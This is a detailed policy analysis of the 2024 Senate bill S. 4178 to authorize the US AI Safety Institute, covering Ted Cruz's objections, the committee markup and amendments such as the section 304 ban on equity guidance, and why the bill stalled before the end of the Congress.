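Finally, Cruz said that Beijing was happy to let Congress do "the work of handicapping the American AI industry for it". He contrasted the European Union's approach, which he considered too bureaucratic, with a more entrepreneurial American tradition. At a hearing on privacy and AI earlier that month, he had argued that Biden's executive actions and many proposals in Congress would punish innovation, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Attempts to Regulate the Totality of the Internet Will Hurt US Prosperity*.

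He was open to AI legislation if it was "incremental and targeted". His model was his own TAKE IT DOWN Act, which dealt with sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, the Senate Commerce Committee's press release on his opening statement, presented that bill as a tailored solution to a real problem. By contrast, he considered the existential dangers of AI "all theoretical" because nobody had seen such damage.

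### How well the sponsors answered him

Cantwell's main reply was that the bill imposed no new requirements on companies. In opening remarks recorded by Forbes, she described the institute as a specialized unit within NIST that writes voluntary guidelines and develops rigorous tests. She said its purpose was to make AI reliable enough for people to use it more widely.

This answered the claim that the bill itself would regulate AI, since a company could have ignored everything the institute published, but not the concern that another agency might make the guidelines binding. In section 121, the sponsors had partly acknowledged that voluntary standards can be a burden by directing federal auditors to consider their effect when studying obstacles to innovation. They could also have barred agencies from turning the institute's guidelines into rules without a new law. That would have met Cruz's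 objection, but it would also have blocked the route by which many safety advocates hoped the guidelines would eventually matter.

On the executive order, Cantwell traced the bill to earlier legislation that she and Young had worked on and Congress had passed. But the institute came from the Biden administration's 2023 work on AI, so Cruz was right that the bill would have put part of Biden's policy into law. The bill would not have codified the whole order, which gave agencies across the government many other instructions. President Trump could have revoked those while leaving the institute in place.

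The Cantwell–Young substitute cited Executive Order 14110 by number in its section on public data, which allowed agencies to offer datasets to a research program "in accordance with" the order. The committee kept the reference, although Cruz expected the order to be gone within months.

His description of the institute as radical fits the substitute poorly. Section 101 didn't mention misinformation, environmental harm or bias, and the sponsors had already replaced much of the language about risk with language about reliability and security. These changes did not persuade him. He may have objected less to the wording than to the institute itself, which Biden appointees had set up and were running. The list of functions also allowed for work it did not name.

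Cruz's claim about who would run the institute was partly a prediction. The substitute put NIST's head in charge and gave no company a vote. Companies would have had influence through the consortium, but so would universities and civil society groups. Cruz overstated the concern, but it was reasonable because large companies can usually send more people to consortium meetings than small ones can.

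His point about theoretical dangers is weaker. AI had caused no catastrophe as of 2024, but the purpose of testing a model for dangerous abilities is to find them before anyone uses them. If the tests had found nothing, the results would have supported his view.

### The postponed markup in May

The committee put S. 4178 on the agenda for a markup in May 2024 but then pulled it, along with the CREATE AI Act and some other bills, according to DLA Piper. The committee did not consider the bill until more than two months later. Axios attributed the repeated delays to "policy and scheduling conflicts" but did not say which had stopped the bill in May.

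Cruz's opposition was probably among the policy conflicts. An industry source told Axios that on 30 July he and Cantwell were still negotiating which bills the committee would take up and how to change them. Cruz had filed dozens of amendments, and the source said debating them could take hours that other senators did not want to spend.

Under Senate rules, a committee can report a bill only while a majority of its members are physically present. If enough members leave during a long series of amendments, the committee has to stop and try again another day. The Senate was about to begin its August recess, so another postponement would have pushed the bill into the autumn election campaign.

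Cruz's TAKE IT DOWN Act was on the same agenda, so both leaders had a reason to let the meeting go ahead. Their negotiations may also explain some of the additions to S. 4178, although no public account describes a deal.

### What happened on 31 July

The session began at 10 a.m. with 33 bills and two nominations on the agenda. Cantwell told members that AI could add as much as $3.8 trillion to the American economy per decade, and warned that China was spending billions to gain an advantage. Cruz then argued against several of the AI bills.

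For S. 4178, the committee worked from the Cantwell–Young substitute instead of the April text. The official results list the bill as passed with the substitute "as amended" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The table shows the proposals known from press reports and a comparison of the two texts. In one case, an amendment the Senate printed for the markup also names the sponsor.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Result |
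|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole bill, with a ten-year moratorium on some AI regulation | Cruz | Not adopted |
| Remove the safety institute from the bill | Cruz | Failed |
| Bar the president from regulating AI without an explicit act of Congress | Cruz | Failed |
| End Biden's executive order on AI | Cruz | Failed |
| Ban certain federal guidance on race, sex and equity in AI (section 304) | Cruz | Adopted |
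| Add energy storage to the work on new materials (section 103) | Schatz, in the printed amendment | Adopted |
| Deny the institute's resources to organizations under certain foreign governments (section 101) | Not identified | Adopted |
| Keep China out of the standards coalitions until it meets a trade condition (section 111) | Not identified | Adopted |
| Ban data sharing with certain countries instead of limiting it (section 201) | Not identified | Adopted |
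| Consider other federal open-data efforts when choosing datasets (section 201) | Not identified | Adopted |
| Add three subjects for prize competitions (section 202) | Not identified | Adopted |
| Create a foundation to support NIST (section 303) | Not identified | Adopted |
| Require certifications and audits for outside fellows (section 305) | Not identified | Adopted |

#### The amendments that failed

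Cruz's replacement text was his most ambitious proposal, and it had no co-sponsors. It would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on AI regulations contained in Biden's order, the AI Bill of Rights (nonbinding principles the White House published in 2022) or any similar document. Congress would have had to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department, and the White House would have had to keep agencies away from certain ideas about race and sex. Axios described the text before the markup, but it is unclear whether Cruz asked for a vote on it. The reported bill is still the sponsors' substitute with additions, so the committee did not adopt Cruz's text.

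He tried to amend the bill to remove the provision establishing the institute. This would have removed the main reason technology companies supported the bill, but much of the rest, including the testbed program, could have survived. The amendment would not have closed the institute, which already existed without a statute.

Another of his amendments would have prevented the president from introducing any regulation or oversight of the AI industry "unless explicitly authorized by an Act of Congress". The word "explicitly" could have made the ban very broad. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, reviews medical software under laws on medical devices in general. If those laws had to mention AI to count as explicit authorization, the amendment might have stopped new safeguards for diagnostic software even where the agency clearly had authority over other medical products.

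Heilweil reported that the committee also voted down an amendment from Cruz to eliminate Biden's order. She did not name the bill he wanted to amend, and it may not have been S. 4178, because he proposed changes to several bills that day.

Republican amendments across the session failed "mostly along party lines", according to DLA Piper. That phrase doesn't show how the bill's Republican sponsors, Young, Blackburn and Wicker, voted on removing the institute. They had to choose between their party's leader on the committee and a central part of their own bill.

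#### Working out what the committee adopted

Comparing the substitute as filed with the text Cantwell reported in December gives the clearest evidence of what passed. The substitute ends at section 302. The reported text continues with sections 303, 304 and 305, and adds the restriction on foreign-controlled organizations and the condition on China. The committee must therefore have made these additions.

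This method shows the changes but not who proposed them or whether members debated each one separately. Sponsors sometimes agree to a group of amendments in advance, and the committee adopts them together. Committee staff may also correct a text after a markup, but they seem to have done little of that here, since a quotation mark missing from section 302 of the substitute is also missing from the reported bill.

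The additions lengthened the bill from 52 printed pages in the substitute to about 82 in the committee's version. The foundation in section 303 accounts for about 22 of the 30 extra pages. The section on the safety institute gained only the restriction on foreign-controlled organizations, so Cruz did not weaken the provision he had attacked most strongly.

#### How many of Cruz's amendments passed?

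Press accounts differ on how many of Cruz's amendments passed. MeriTalk reported that he "unsuccessfully offered several amendments" aimed at the executive order, but that the committee approved at least one other. Transformer wrote that several of his amendments to the bill passed. Both described only one successful amendment, the ban on equity guidance that became section 304. It resembles the part of his replacement text about race and sex. The rest of that text did not make it into the bill.

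Both accounts can be true if Cruz also proposed some of the additions whose sponsors are not identified. Section 305 could plausibly be his because it deals with outside influence on agencies, one of his complaints. The provisions on China and foreign governments would also have suited him, but they would have suited many members of both parties. The evidence confirms only one successful Cruz amendment, though there may have been others.

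### Section 305: outside fellows in federal agencies

Federal agencies often rely on people they don't employ. A professor may spend a year at an agency while her university continues to pay her, or a foundation may cover the salary of a specialist the agency could not otherwise afford. This is useful in AI, where private salaries are far above government pay. Critics worry that whoever pays these people gains influence over public policy. Defenders reply that without these arrangements, agencies would know less about the technology and depend even more on what companies tell them.

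Section 305 would have let these arrangements continue but required more paperwork. It defined a "temporary fellow" as any fellow, contractor, consultant or other person who worked for an agency without being a federal employee.

Before a fellow could start work under the bill on AI or another critical technology, the fellow and the head of the agency would both have to sign a certification that the fellow would not perform any "inherently governmental functions". These are tasks so closely connected to the public interest that only government employees may do them, such as setting an agency's policy or awarding its contracts. Within 30 days, the agency would have to send a copy to the White House budget office and to the senior member from each party on four congressional committees.

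Each agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, would also have to audit its use of fellows every year. The audit had to cover:

- how many fellows the agency used
- which organizations paid them for that work
- what work they did
- which legal authority the agency had used to bring them in
- whether the fellows and the agency were following the certification rules

The agency would have 30 days to send the findings to the budget office and the same members of Congress. These would include the senior minority members as well as the chairs, so the minority would not have to rely on the majority to share the findings. Section 305 would not require anyone to publish the results.

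A foundation might pay the salary of a researcher who spends a year at NIST working on tests for dangerous AI capabilities. She could design and run the tests and advise on a guideline, but she could not decide whether NIST should adopt it. The audit would name the foundation. If several fellows with the same funder were working on the same guideline, Congress could see the pattern and ask about it.

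The line between advising and deciding is often unclear. An official who lacks technical knowledge may approve whatever the fellow drafts, so the funder could influence the result even if the fellow complied with the certification. Disclosure is more useful than the signed certification because it lets others judge that influence.

#### What it would have missed

Section 305 does not address the Republican aide's complaint to Axios, which was about people who had left technology companies for jobs in the administration. Once the government hires such people, they are federal employees, not "temporary fellows". The section would have required certification for an unpaid academic visitor but not for a former AI company executive on NIST's payroll.

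The section applied only to executive agencies, so it would not have covered privately funded fellows in congressional offices either. Senators may rely on such fellows when drafting AI bills, so Congress would have imposed scrutiny on the executive branch that it did not impose on itself.

It is also unclear how much of the safety institute's work the rules would have covered. They applied to work "under this Act", meaning S. 4178, but section 101 would have placed the institute in a different law, the National Institute of Standards and Technology Act. NIST might have argued that the institute's fellows worked under that older law and did not need certifications. The committee probably intended to include the fellows, since the institute was the bill's best-known provision, and a short cross-reference would have settled the question.

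#### What it would have covered by accident

The definition of a fellow was so broad that it could have included thousands of people not normally called fellows, such as the contractors' staff at the national laboratories. A physicist with 20 years at Oak Ridge might have needed a certification from the energy secretary before testing an AI model under section 102, because she is not a federal employee. The phrase "any other person performing work for the agency" makes it difficult to argue that she worked for the laboratory instead of the department.

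The agency's head had to sign each certification, and the section did not mention delegating this. If officials could not delegate it, a cabinet secretary might have had to sign forms for everyone from visiting professors to software contractors, and the work would have waited until the forms were signed. A minimum length of service, or an exception for established laboratory staff, would have avoided most of this burden.

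The audits in section 305 complement the foundation in section 303 reasonably well. The foundation could have brought more guest researchers to NIST, and the audits would have shown who was paying them. But an audit that listed only the foundation might have hidden the original source of the money. To find it, a reader would have had to check the foundation's annual list of donors, which might not have linked particular gifts to particular fellows.

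### Final approval by voice vote

The committee approved the amended bill by voice vote, in which members say "aye" or "no" and the chair announces which side has won. The clerk records the result but no names or totals. A member who wants each senator's vote recorded can ask for a roll call.

Voice votes save time, which mattered on a day with 33 bills. By then, S. 4178 contained both a safety institute that Cruz had called radical and a ban on equity guidance that many Democrats disliked. With a voice vote, members could also let the bill through without putting Democrats on record for the ban or Republicans on record for the institute.

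When a bill passes this way, the result doesn't show how many members opposed it. Seven of the committee's members sponsored the bill, so their support is clear. Cruz's speech leaves little doubt that he opposed the bill as the sponsors had written it, but he may or may not have voted against the amended version. The positions of most other members are harder to determine, particularly those of Republicans who had not sponsored the bill.

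A roll call on S. 4178 would have shown how divided the Senate Commerce Committee was over the bill. That day, the committee recorded votes of 19 to 7 to pass the CREATE AI Act and 14 to 12 during its work on a broadband bill. The seven senators who opposed the CREATE AI Act did not necessarily oppose S. 4178, since the CREATE AI Act concerned access to computing power and S. 4178 concerned an institute for testing AI.

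The committee recorded no individual votes on final approval, so even a full committee report would not have shown how each member voted. MeriTalk described the bill as having "significant bipartisan support" apart from Cruz's objections. The list of sponsors supports that description, but the vote does not show how many Republicans agreed with Cruz.

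## The ban on equity guidance in section 304

Cruz failed to remove the safety institute from S. 4178, but the committee accepted a restriction he proposed that applied well beyond the institute. Section 304 required the president, acting through the director of the White House science office, to issue a "technology directive" on AI and other automated systems within seven days of enactment. The directive had to prohibit any agency action, rule or guidance containing policies that "require, recommend, promote, or encourage" any of 13 listed concepts.

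Section 304 would have applied beyond work under the bill, unlike the rules on outside fellows in section 305. It would have covered a Labor Department rule on hiring software, a banking regulator's letter about credit scoring, and the Department of Veterans Affairs' policy on its own diagnostic tools. It restricted only federal agencies, so companies could have gone on testing their products for bias, and states could have required them to. The section had no exceptions or expiry date, and it did not define "technology directive".

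### Nine statements about race and sex

Nine of the 13 concepts have no direct connection to AI. Agencies could not promote the ideas that:

- one race or sex is inherently superior to another
- the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist
- people are racist, sexist or oppressive because of their own race or sex, even if unconsciously
- someone should suffer worse treatment partly or wholly because of race or sex
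- members of one race or sex can't and shouldn't try to disregard race and sex when dealing with others
- race or sex determines a person's moral character
- people are responsible for what others of their race or sex did in the past
- people should feel guilt or distress because of their race or sex
- merit and hard work are racist or sexist ideas, or one race invented them to oppress another

The drafters took this list from *Combating Race and Sex Stereotyping* (2020), an executive order that President Trump signed that September, which called the items "divisive concepts". Section 304 lists the same nine concepts in the same order, with only small changes in wording.

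Trump's order barred agencies, the military and federal contractors from teaching the concepts in workplace training, and one of its examples was training material from Sandia, a national laboratory. It still allowed agencies to promote diversity in ways consistent with the order, and teachers to discuss the concepts objectively in academic courses. Section 304 left out both allowances. In December 2020 a federal judge in California blocked the parts of the order covering contractors and grant recipients, partly on free speech grounds. The White House's *Advancing Racial Equity and Support for Underserved Communities Through the Federal Government* (2021) revoked the whole order on President Biden's first day in office.

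These nine prohibitions would probably have changed little, since agencies rarely express views about collective guilt in their advice on AI, and treating people worse because of their race was already illegal in most of the settings agencies regulate.

### Four statements about AI

The other four concepts were new, and they covered advice that agencies were actually giving in 2024. The U.S. Senate's reported text barred agencies from promoting the ideas that:

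- AI should be "designed in an equitable way that prevents disparate impacts"
- developers and users of AI should modify input data to prevent disparate impacts
- they should assess a system's disparate impact or effect on equity before putting it into use
- agencies should review input data to make sure that a system fits the agency's view of bias or misinformation and contains nothing contrary to the government's positions

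A disparate impact is an outcome that falls more heavily on one protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Discrimination law protects groups on grounds such as race, sex, religion, age and disability.

Much of this wording seems to respond to the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), which held that "systems should be used and designed in an equitable way" and called for "proactive equity assessments" and representative data. Cruz seems to have saved section 304 from his failed replacement text, since Axios reported that that text also targeted the idea that the country is fundamentally racist or sexist.

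The first two AI provisions cover more than race and sex, because they include impacts based on a protected class "or other societal classification". The bill doesn't define that phrase, which could include income or whether someone lives in the country or the city. An agency might have had to drop advice that speech recognition should work for people with a stutter, or that a medical tool developed in large city hospitals should not perform worse in rural ones.

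The provision on reviewing data joins its two conditions with "and", so an agency might have been free to recommend checking data for bias, as long as it didn't also recommend checking that the data agreed with government positions.

### A hiring tool that passes fewer women

Suppose a company develops software that screens job applicants, and an employer tries it on 100 men and 100 women. It passes 60 of the men and 40 of the women, so the women's pass rate is two-thirds of the men's.

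Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Here the tool would have to pass at least 48 women to meet that threshold. The ratio alone can mislead when the numbers are small. A tool that passed six of ten men and four of ten women would have the same ratio, quite possibly by chance. With 100 in each group, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 200 trials if men and women were equally likely to pass.

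The developer asks a federal agency what to do. The table shows how section 304 would probably have affected the answer.

| Possible advice | Could an agency give it under section 304? |
|---|---|
| Test the tool's effect on women before selling it | No |
| Redesign the tool so that it doesn't screen out women disproportionately | No |
| Change the training data that causes the gap | No |
| Check the results after a year of use | Unclear, because the ban on recommending assessments covers only those before deployment |
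| Check that a high score predicts good work | Yes |
| Make the tool more accurate for all applicants | Yes |
| Set a lower pass mark for women | No, and Title VII already makes this illegal for employers |

The advice about accuracy would have let agencies partly avoid the ban. If the tool misread women's résumés, an agency could have recommended a fix on grounds of accuracy. This would not have helped if the tool worked as designed but relied on an unnecessary criterion, such as an unbroken work history, which fewer women have because more of them take time off to raise children.

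#### What the law would still have required

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination, including some practices with an unintended disparate impact. If rejected women sued and showed that the tool caused the gap, the employer would have to prove that the tool was job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, the women could win by identifying a less discriminatory method that met the employer's needs but that the employer refused to adopt.

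Section 304 did not amend Title VII, so the employer would still have had good reason to carry out the assessment, even though no agency could recommend it. The developer might have needed an assessment too. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a claim against the software company Workday on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers using its screening tools.

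The effect on existing regulations is less clear. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Discrimination defined* (1978) treats a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer can justify it. This rule applies to software as well as paper tests, and it encourages employers to prevent disparate impacts. Read literally, the directive would have stopped agencies from applying it to AI. Courts are reluctant to conclude that Congress has repealed part of a law without mentioning it, so the right to sue would probably have survived, but agencies might have lost the power to explain that right.

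The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had published such an explanation in 2023, describing how the four-fifths rule applied to algorithms and encouraging employers to keep checking their own results. Without such guidance, a large employer could ask its lawyers, but a small one might take the vendor's word. Section 304 might also have given consultants more business, although Cruz had complained at the markup that AI regulation would enrich "the consultant and contractor class".

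### Cruz's reasons

Nobody debated the ban at the markup, so the best evidence of Cruz's reasons comes from his other remarks. At the July 2024 hearing on privacy and AI, he said that officials who talked about stopping "bias", "misinformation" or "discrimination" in AI systems were using "code for 'speech police'", according to the Senate Commerce Committee. He also objected to a privacy bill because he thought its rules on algorithms used civil rights as a pretext for controlling speech. In 2025, after the Senate rejected his attempt to limit state regulation of AI, he blamed, among others, groups that wanted to use state rules "to mandate woke AI", according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

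This worry makes most sense for chatbots. If an agency decides what counts as misinformation and then reviews a developer's training data, it can influence what millions of people read. The ban on promoting such reviews addresses that danger. But the hiring tool doesn't publish anything, and checking whether it rejects qualified women has little to do with speech.

A better argument for the rest of the section, which Cruz doesn't seem to have made in public, is that a developer warned about a disparity may quietly adjust the results until the numbers match, treating some people worse because of their race or sex. In a related case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the results. Congress could have addressed this concern by barring agencies from recommending different treatment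 for different groups. Section 304 went much further by also barring them from recommending that anyone measure the disparity before deployment.

### Did the amendment gut the bill?

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had helped write the AI Bill of Rights as a White House official, thought the amendment destroyed Cantwell's bill. In a post quoted by IT Brew, he wrote that it also "guts the AI EO, the OMB guidance" and any later federal action on AI. The EO was Biden's executive order on AI, and the OMB guidance was a set of rules that the White House budget office had issued in March 2024 for agencies' own use of AI.

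He was right about the budget office's rules, which required agencies to assess how certain AI systems affected equity and to reduce algorithmic discrimination. Section 304 would have prohibited much of that. Biden's order also had a section on equity and civil rights. If S. 4178 had become law in December 2024, Biden would have had seven days to issue a directive against part of his own policy.

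His description of the bill itself was exaggerated. The safety institute, the testbeds and the prizes would have worked much as before, because Cantwell and Young had already removed most of the language about bias and rights from those provisions. Testing whether AI can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons doesn't depend on advice about disparate impact. NIST could also have continued to publish error rates for different groups, as it had done for face recognition, as long as it didn't recommend equitable design. Its AI Risk Management Framework would have been harder to keep unchanged, since it lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", among the qualities of trustworthy AI.

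Some press coverage made the amendment hard to judge. MeriTalk mentioned only statements about race and sex, while Transformer quoted the provisions on equitable design and assessments. IT Brew described a directive that would restrict what generative AI could recommend, but the section restricted agencies rather than the models themselves.

### Why the Democrats accepted it

The ban passed as part of a package. In the recording published by Forbes, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, moved to report the Cantwell–Young substitute with nine amendments, which she identified only by sponsor and number. Two were Cruz's, so he won at least one change besides the ban. No one discussed either amendment.

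The Democrats probably had the votes to reject the ban. Cruz later called up three more amendments to S. 4178, and the committee defeated them 14 to 12, 14 to 12 and 15 to 11, with all 14 members on the Democratic side voting against each one.

A committee spokesperson told FedScoop, in a statement IT Brew later quoted, that Cantwell had accepted the amendment to avoid giving Cruz "a platform to amplify divisive rhetoric and delay committee progress". Cantwell expected "many opportunities to fix the legislation", the spokesperson said, and had acted "with the support of the other Republican Senators". The last phrase could mean that those senators supported the ban, or that accepting it helped keep their support for the bill.

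Time was a concern because the agenda was crowded, and the committee finished with S. 4178 in under 20 minutes. The form of the amendment may also have mattered. A senator who objected to the provisions on AI would have had to vote against a list that also condemned the idea that one race is superior to another. Accepting the package avoided a vote that would have been easy to misrepresent in an election year.

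Still, the Democrats took a considerable risk by giving up a vote they could probably have won for a chance to remove the section later, when they might need Republican cooperation. DLA Piper warned two days after the markup that there would be "very limited time" on the Senate floor. Section 304 was still in the bill when Cantwell filed it in December because she could report only what the committee had approved.

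### What the executive branch did without a statute

President Trump pursued much of section 304's agenda through executive action after he returned to office. In his first week back, he signed Executive Order 14179, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The EEOC removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website the same month. BGR Group's *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025) described a wider shift from oversight to deregulation and innovation.

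In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had revised its agreement with members of the safety institute's consortium, removing mentions of AI safety and fairness and asking members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In April, the White House budget office replaced the 2024 rules on agencies' use of AI. The new rules still required agencies to consider the effects of high-impact systems on civil rights before using them, but dropped the instructions on equity.

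In another order that month, Trump went further than section 304 and told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact laws and regulations in every field, not only AI. In September, the Associated Press reported that the EEOC would close its pending disparate-impact complaints. The women in the hiring example could still sue the employer because Title VII hadn't changed, but probably without the agency's help. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) still appeared among the Labor Department's regulations in June 2026.

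On 23 July 2025, the administration published an AI Action Plan recommending that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. At the markup, Cruz had attacked NIST's guidance for covering nearly the same subjects.

On the same day, Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directed agencies to buy only large language models that were "truth-seeking", which included giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty. The models also had to be ideologically neutral, so developers could not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or could readily see them. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the "ideological dogmas" that models should not favor. It applied only to federal purchases, so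 a company could still sell a different model to other customers. The budget office issued detailed instructions in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

This order is in tension with section 304. Cruz's amendment would have stopped agencies from promoting reviews that check training data against the government's own view of bias, whereas Trump had agencies judge whether a model was biased before they bought it. The two could perhaps have coexisted, because the order let vendors show compliance through documents such as a model's instructions and test results, without handing over training data. But section 304 might have prevented an official from inspecting the data for "woke" content.

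The administration also targeted state AI laws, which section 304 had left alone. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against those he considered burdensome. The order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and argued that it might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Is About to Hand Corporate America a License to Discriminate* warned that if federal oversight were removed and state laws then overridden, companies would rush to adopt discriminatory systems because these were cheaper than human decision-makers and hard to challenge in court.

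A future president who supports equity guidance can revoke these orders, whereas only Congress could have repealed section 304.

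## Why the bill never reached a floor vote

Cantwell let the equity ban into S. 4178 because she expected later chances to remove it. On 1 August 2024, the day after the markup, Schumer told the Senate that it was "making important progress on drafting AI legislation", according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*. Five months later the Congress ended without a floor vote on the bill in either chamber.

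The best-documented reason is opposition from Cruz and a few other Senate Republicans. Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) reported in December that these senators had kept several AI measures, including S. 4178, out of legislation that Congress had to pass by the end of the year. The 5 November election strengthened their position, because Republicans won the Senate and could wait until they held the majority.

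### Why Cantwell filed it so late

Cantwell filed some of the bills from the July markup almost at once. The Congressional Budget Office's table of 6 December shows that the committee reported the NSF AI Education Act and the Promoting United States Leadership in Standards Act on 1 August. The same table still listed S. 4178 as only "ordered reported." Cantwell filed it on 18 December, without a written report, and it became number 725 on the calendar.

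The delay is poor evidence that anyone had singled out S. 4178, because other bills waited just as long. The CREATE AI Act and Luján's TEST AI Act reached the Senate on 17 December, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2024). The budget office's table lists several more that were still waiting on 6 December, including one on heat illness and one renewing a marine conservation program in Cantwell's own state.

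There is no public explanation for the wait. Cantwell may have held back the disputed AI bills while she negotiated over their text. Her staff may also have seen no need to hurry, since negotiators can add a bill to a larger one before the committee reports it. The Senate can also pass a bill that no committee has considered, if no senator objects. On 21 December, it passed a marine debris bill the day its sponsor introduced it, according to EESI's *Environment Energy Congressional Round Up* (2024), a newsletter on environmental legislation.

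The late filing probably did little harm by itself. It mattered most for an ordinary floor debate, and Schumer could have avoided that problem by putting a new bill with the same text directly on the calendar, which Senate rules allow. But by 18 December a place on the calendar was of little use, because the Senate passed the annual defense bill that day and congressional leaders had published their year-end spending deal the evening before. Cantwell may have filed S. 4178 mainly to give the next Congress an official text to start from.

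### A recorded floor vote

To bring up the bill over Cruz's objection, Schumer would have needed 60 votes to end debate on the motion to proceed. Democrats and independents held 51 seats. The bill's four Republican sponsors would have brought the total to 55, so he would have needed at least five more Republicans.

Schumer might have found the votes. Heinrich told Bloomberg Government that there was relative consensus in the Senate on the importance of NIST's role (*Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*, 2024). But a senator who supported NIST could still have been reluctant to vote for a bill that the next chairman of the Commerce Committee opposed. Schumer never brought the bill to a vote, and the Senate's list of actions on S. 4178 ends with its placement on the calendar.

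The main obstacle was time. Senators were away for most of August and again from late September to campaign. When they returned in November, 24 legislative days were left, according to Axios' *What to watch tech lame duck* (2024), and Democrats' main priority was to confirm as many of Biden's judicial nominees as possible. Federal judges serve for life, and Democrats were about to lose the power to confirm them, whereas an AI bill with Republican sponsors could be reintroduced later.

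Still, Schumer, who had joined the bill as a sponsor, set the Senate's schedule, so the shortage of time was partly his own choice. Axios' *AI regulation faces tough path post-election* (2024) had suggested that if his talks with the House failed, he might force a vote on an AI package just to put Republicans on the spot, but he didn't. On 10 December he told the Senate that it would continue confirming nominees, and that he had moved the night before to end debate on two nominations to the National Labor Relations Board.

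### Unanimous consent

In the same weeks, the Senate passed many bills quickly. The Congressional Record's *The Calendar* (2024) shows that on 19 December, Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, asked to take up eight bills from the calendar together, and nobody objected. At least one bill from the July markup had already passed this way, on 21 November according to the bill-tracking site LegiPlex.

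S. 4178 could pass by unanimous consent only if no senator objected, including Cruz, who had called the institute radical. There is no public record that he placed a formal hold or that anyone asked for consent to pass the bill. It is therefore an inference that he blocked passage by this route, but a fairly safe one. Leaders normally check privately for objections before requesting consent, and Cruz had fought the bill in committee and was fighting it again in the year-end talks.

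Section 304's ban on equity guidance would have made unanimous consent even harder to get. A Democrat who disliked the ban could have objected to the reported text, and Cruz could have objected to any version without it.

### The annual defense bill

Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for more than six decades, so members often try to attach unrelated bills to it. The law firm Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024) reports that Schumer and other senators increasingly described the defense bill as the most likely way to pass AI legislation in 2024.

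Early versions of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) did not include S. 4178. On 20 September the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee filed a package of 93 amendments. Akin Gump's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024) lists the AI provisions in that package and in both chambers' bills. They include military pilot programs and a security center at the National Security Agency, but not the safety institute from S. 4178. One of the two leaders, Wicker, was a sponsor of S. 4178, so the omission probably didn't reflect hostility to the bill. House and Senate negotiators could still have added the institute to the final text.

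By then, Schumer and House Speaker Mike Johnson were discussing a wider AI deal for the weeks after the election. A source told Axios that the talks were going well, and Axios listed S. 4178 among the research bills Congress would focus on.

On 21 October, more than 60 companies, nonprofits and universities also asked the four congressional leaders to authorize the institute before the end of the year, in a letter organized by the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The signers included Lockheed Martin, as well as Google and Anthropic, which had not signed the July letter. ARI's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute* quoted the group's president, Brad Carson, calling authorization "the single most important AI policy lawmakers can pass" that year. The letter showed that the institute had wide support, but it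 was unlikely to persuade Cruz, who distrusted the large technology companies that had signed it. By mid-December, ARI was lobbying to keep other measures, on deepfakes and on investment in China, in the spending deal.

The bill's supporters remained hopeful after the election. In NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*, Obernolte, the Republican who led the House version, said he was "highly confident that at least part of it will be able to move". Lieu, his Democratic partner, saw "a reasonable shot". Rounds, who had just joined the Senate bill, argued that agencies could share NIST's experts, since the government couldn't afford to have each agency hire its own.

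Negotiators released the final defense bill on 7 December. Most of its AI provisions concerned the military, and it "notably did not include codification of the U.S. AI Safety Institute", according to the lobbying firm Franklin Square Group's *Yippee Ki-Yay, NDAA* (2024). It also left out the bills on the National AI Research Resource and quantum research. Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024) reported that the deal between Schumer and Johnson "didn't materialize". The House passed the defense bill on 11 December, and the Senate passed it 85 to 14 a week later, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025).

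A few senators were able to keep out a bill with nine sponsors, including the majority leader, probably because of a custom in these negotiations. When a provision falls under another committee's jurisdiction, the negotiators usually want both parties' leaders on that committee to accept it, because a fight over a side issue could delay the whole defense bill. Cruz was the Republican leader on Commerce. Axios, however, didn't explain how the objections worked or name the other hold-outs.

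### The year-end spending law

Government funding was due to run out on 20 December. On 17 December, congressional leaders released a continuing resolution, a stopgap bill that would have funded agencies until 14 March. It ran to 1,547 pages because members had added many unrelated measures, including Cruz's TAKE IT DOWN Act, limits on American investment in Chinese technology, and bills on chip supply chains and 6G networks. Axios' *Congress slips AI, China competition bills into CR* (2024) did not list S. 4178 among the measures, and reported that sponsors of other AI bills had failed to get them in.

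The deal collapsed the next day. Elon Musk had attacked it in dozens of posts, and Trump then called for a simpler bill, according to Axios' *Tech measures in limbo after CR collapse* (2024). House Republicans wrote a much shorter replacement, and Axios' *Tech measures are not in the new CR* (2024) reported that it contained none of the technology bills from the first deal. Musk's campaign stopped those bills but not S. 4178, which the negotiators had already left out.

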